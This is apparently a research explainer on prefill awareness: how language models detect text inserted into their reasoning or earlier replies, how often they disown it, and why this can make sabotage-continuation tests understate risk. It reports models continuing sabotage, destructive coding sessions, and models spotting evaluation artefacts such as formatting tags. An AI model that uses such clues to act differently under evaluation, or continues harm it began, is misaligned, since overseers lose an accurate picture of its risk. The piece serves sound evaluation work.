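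They then inserted text as part of the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply followed by the user asking for a final choice. Some insertions supported the model's usual preference and others opposed it, which helped separate the effect of an unusual opinion from the effect of text the model hadn't written. The researchers also asked about untouched text to measure false alarms. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the test.

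Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on their position, and never disowned unaltered text. These are conservative estimates, since the model had to answer immediately, without reasoning. With the strongest form of questioning, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. However, users cannot edit Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so the researchers had to put the text in a visible block, which may have made those insertions look odd.

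Detection and resistance often came apart in Opus 4.5:

| Place of the inserted text | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. They also depended on different features of the text. Having another model rephrase the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much better at detecting it but had little consistent effect on resistance. All eight models resisted much more when the inserted reasoning argued against their preferred answer. A model can therefore return to its usual answer simply because it prefers that answer.

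### The 88% result and its missing control

Wang and colleagues also ran a misalignment test similar to AISI's. After each continuation, they asked the model whether it had written the earlier assistant messages. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of them.

The 88% alone does not show that Opus 4.5 can detect inserted text, because the test did not measure false alarms, where the model disowns messages it did write. Measuring them would require seriously misaligned transcripts written by Opus 4.5 itself, which researchers can rarely get it to produce. Without them, the model might be recognising foreign text, or it might be disowning anything bad. A common measure for such tests is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted text that the model disowns and the share of its own text that it claims. If Opus 4.5 also disowned 88% of its own misaligned messages, its balanced accuracy would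 be $(88\% + 12\%)/2 = 50\%$, the same as guessing.

This comparison is possible with harmless agent transcripts, where the models often relied on superficial clues. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful attempts. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own programming runs from others' fairly well but did little better than chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

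The testing software introduced some clues that a model had not written the earlier messages. When Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it added formatting tags that were visible only in the raw requests. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags when explaining why it thought the messages were not its own. Removing them substantially changed its answers.

A model that can detect an inserted turn when asked may not mention it unprompted. Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in ordinary conversations and tested 14 models. Several could distinguish the replacements from the originals when asked, but when simply told to continue, they almost never mentioned the change, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Silence does not prove that the change had no effect, since a model may resist it without comment.

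The 88% figure should not be applied to AISI's sabotage results, because Opus 4.5 was not among AISI's four models and the two tests used different transcripts. Kirk and colleagues found low prefill awareness in all four models, but they measured it on sabotage trajectories they had worked to make realistic, and that work may have removed some of the clues to the prefill.

Prefill awareness can make a model look safer than it is when the evaluator wants to learn whether the model would continue its own sabotage. It is not a problem when the evaluator wants to know how a model handles work inherited from another agent, because the instructions can state that another agent did the earlier steps.

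### Checking for prefill awareness and reducing it

An evaluator can check for the problem by asking the model whether it wrote the earlier text. The question should come after the continuation so that it can't affect it. The evaluator should also ask this about transcripts the model did write, with the same tools, formatting and mix of successes and failures. Warning the model in advance is a poor alternative because, in Wang and colleagues' tests, warnings increased both detection and resistance but also led models to disown more of their own text.

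The evaluator should compare the raw requests sent to the model to remove obvious clues, since a transcript viewer may hide added tags. Rewriting the inserted text in the tested model's style should also help. Explicit detection fell when Wang and colleagues generated the insertions by imitating examples of the model's own replies.

To test whether awareness affects the result, the evaluator can also write each sabotage history in two styles, one close to the tested model's and one clearly foreign, with the same actions in both. If the model detects the foreign version more often but continues the sabotage equally often in both, detection probably has little influence on the continuation rate. If it continues the sabotage more often in the familiar style, a test with foreign histories underestimates the risk.

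The best prefixes come from the tested model's own misbehaviour. For example, an evaluator could cut Anthropic's destructive coding sessions just after the destructive action, instead of just before it, to test whether the model continues harm that it began. These prefixes would also provide a false-alarm control for the authorship question, at least for minor misconduct. If a model misbehaves very rarely, the evaluator can sample many actions from the same risky situation and keep the few harmful ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, collecting 50 such prefixes takes about 50,000 samples. These prefixes would still come only from situations that the evaluator thought to try. New models also need new prefixes because, as Anthropic notes, one model's transcripts differ from those that a later model would produce.
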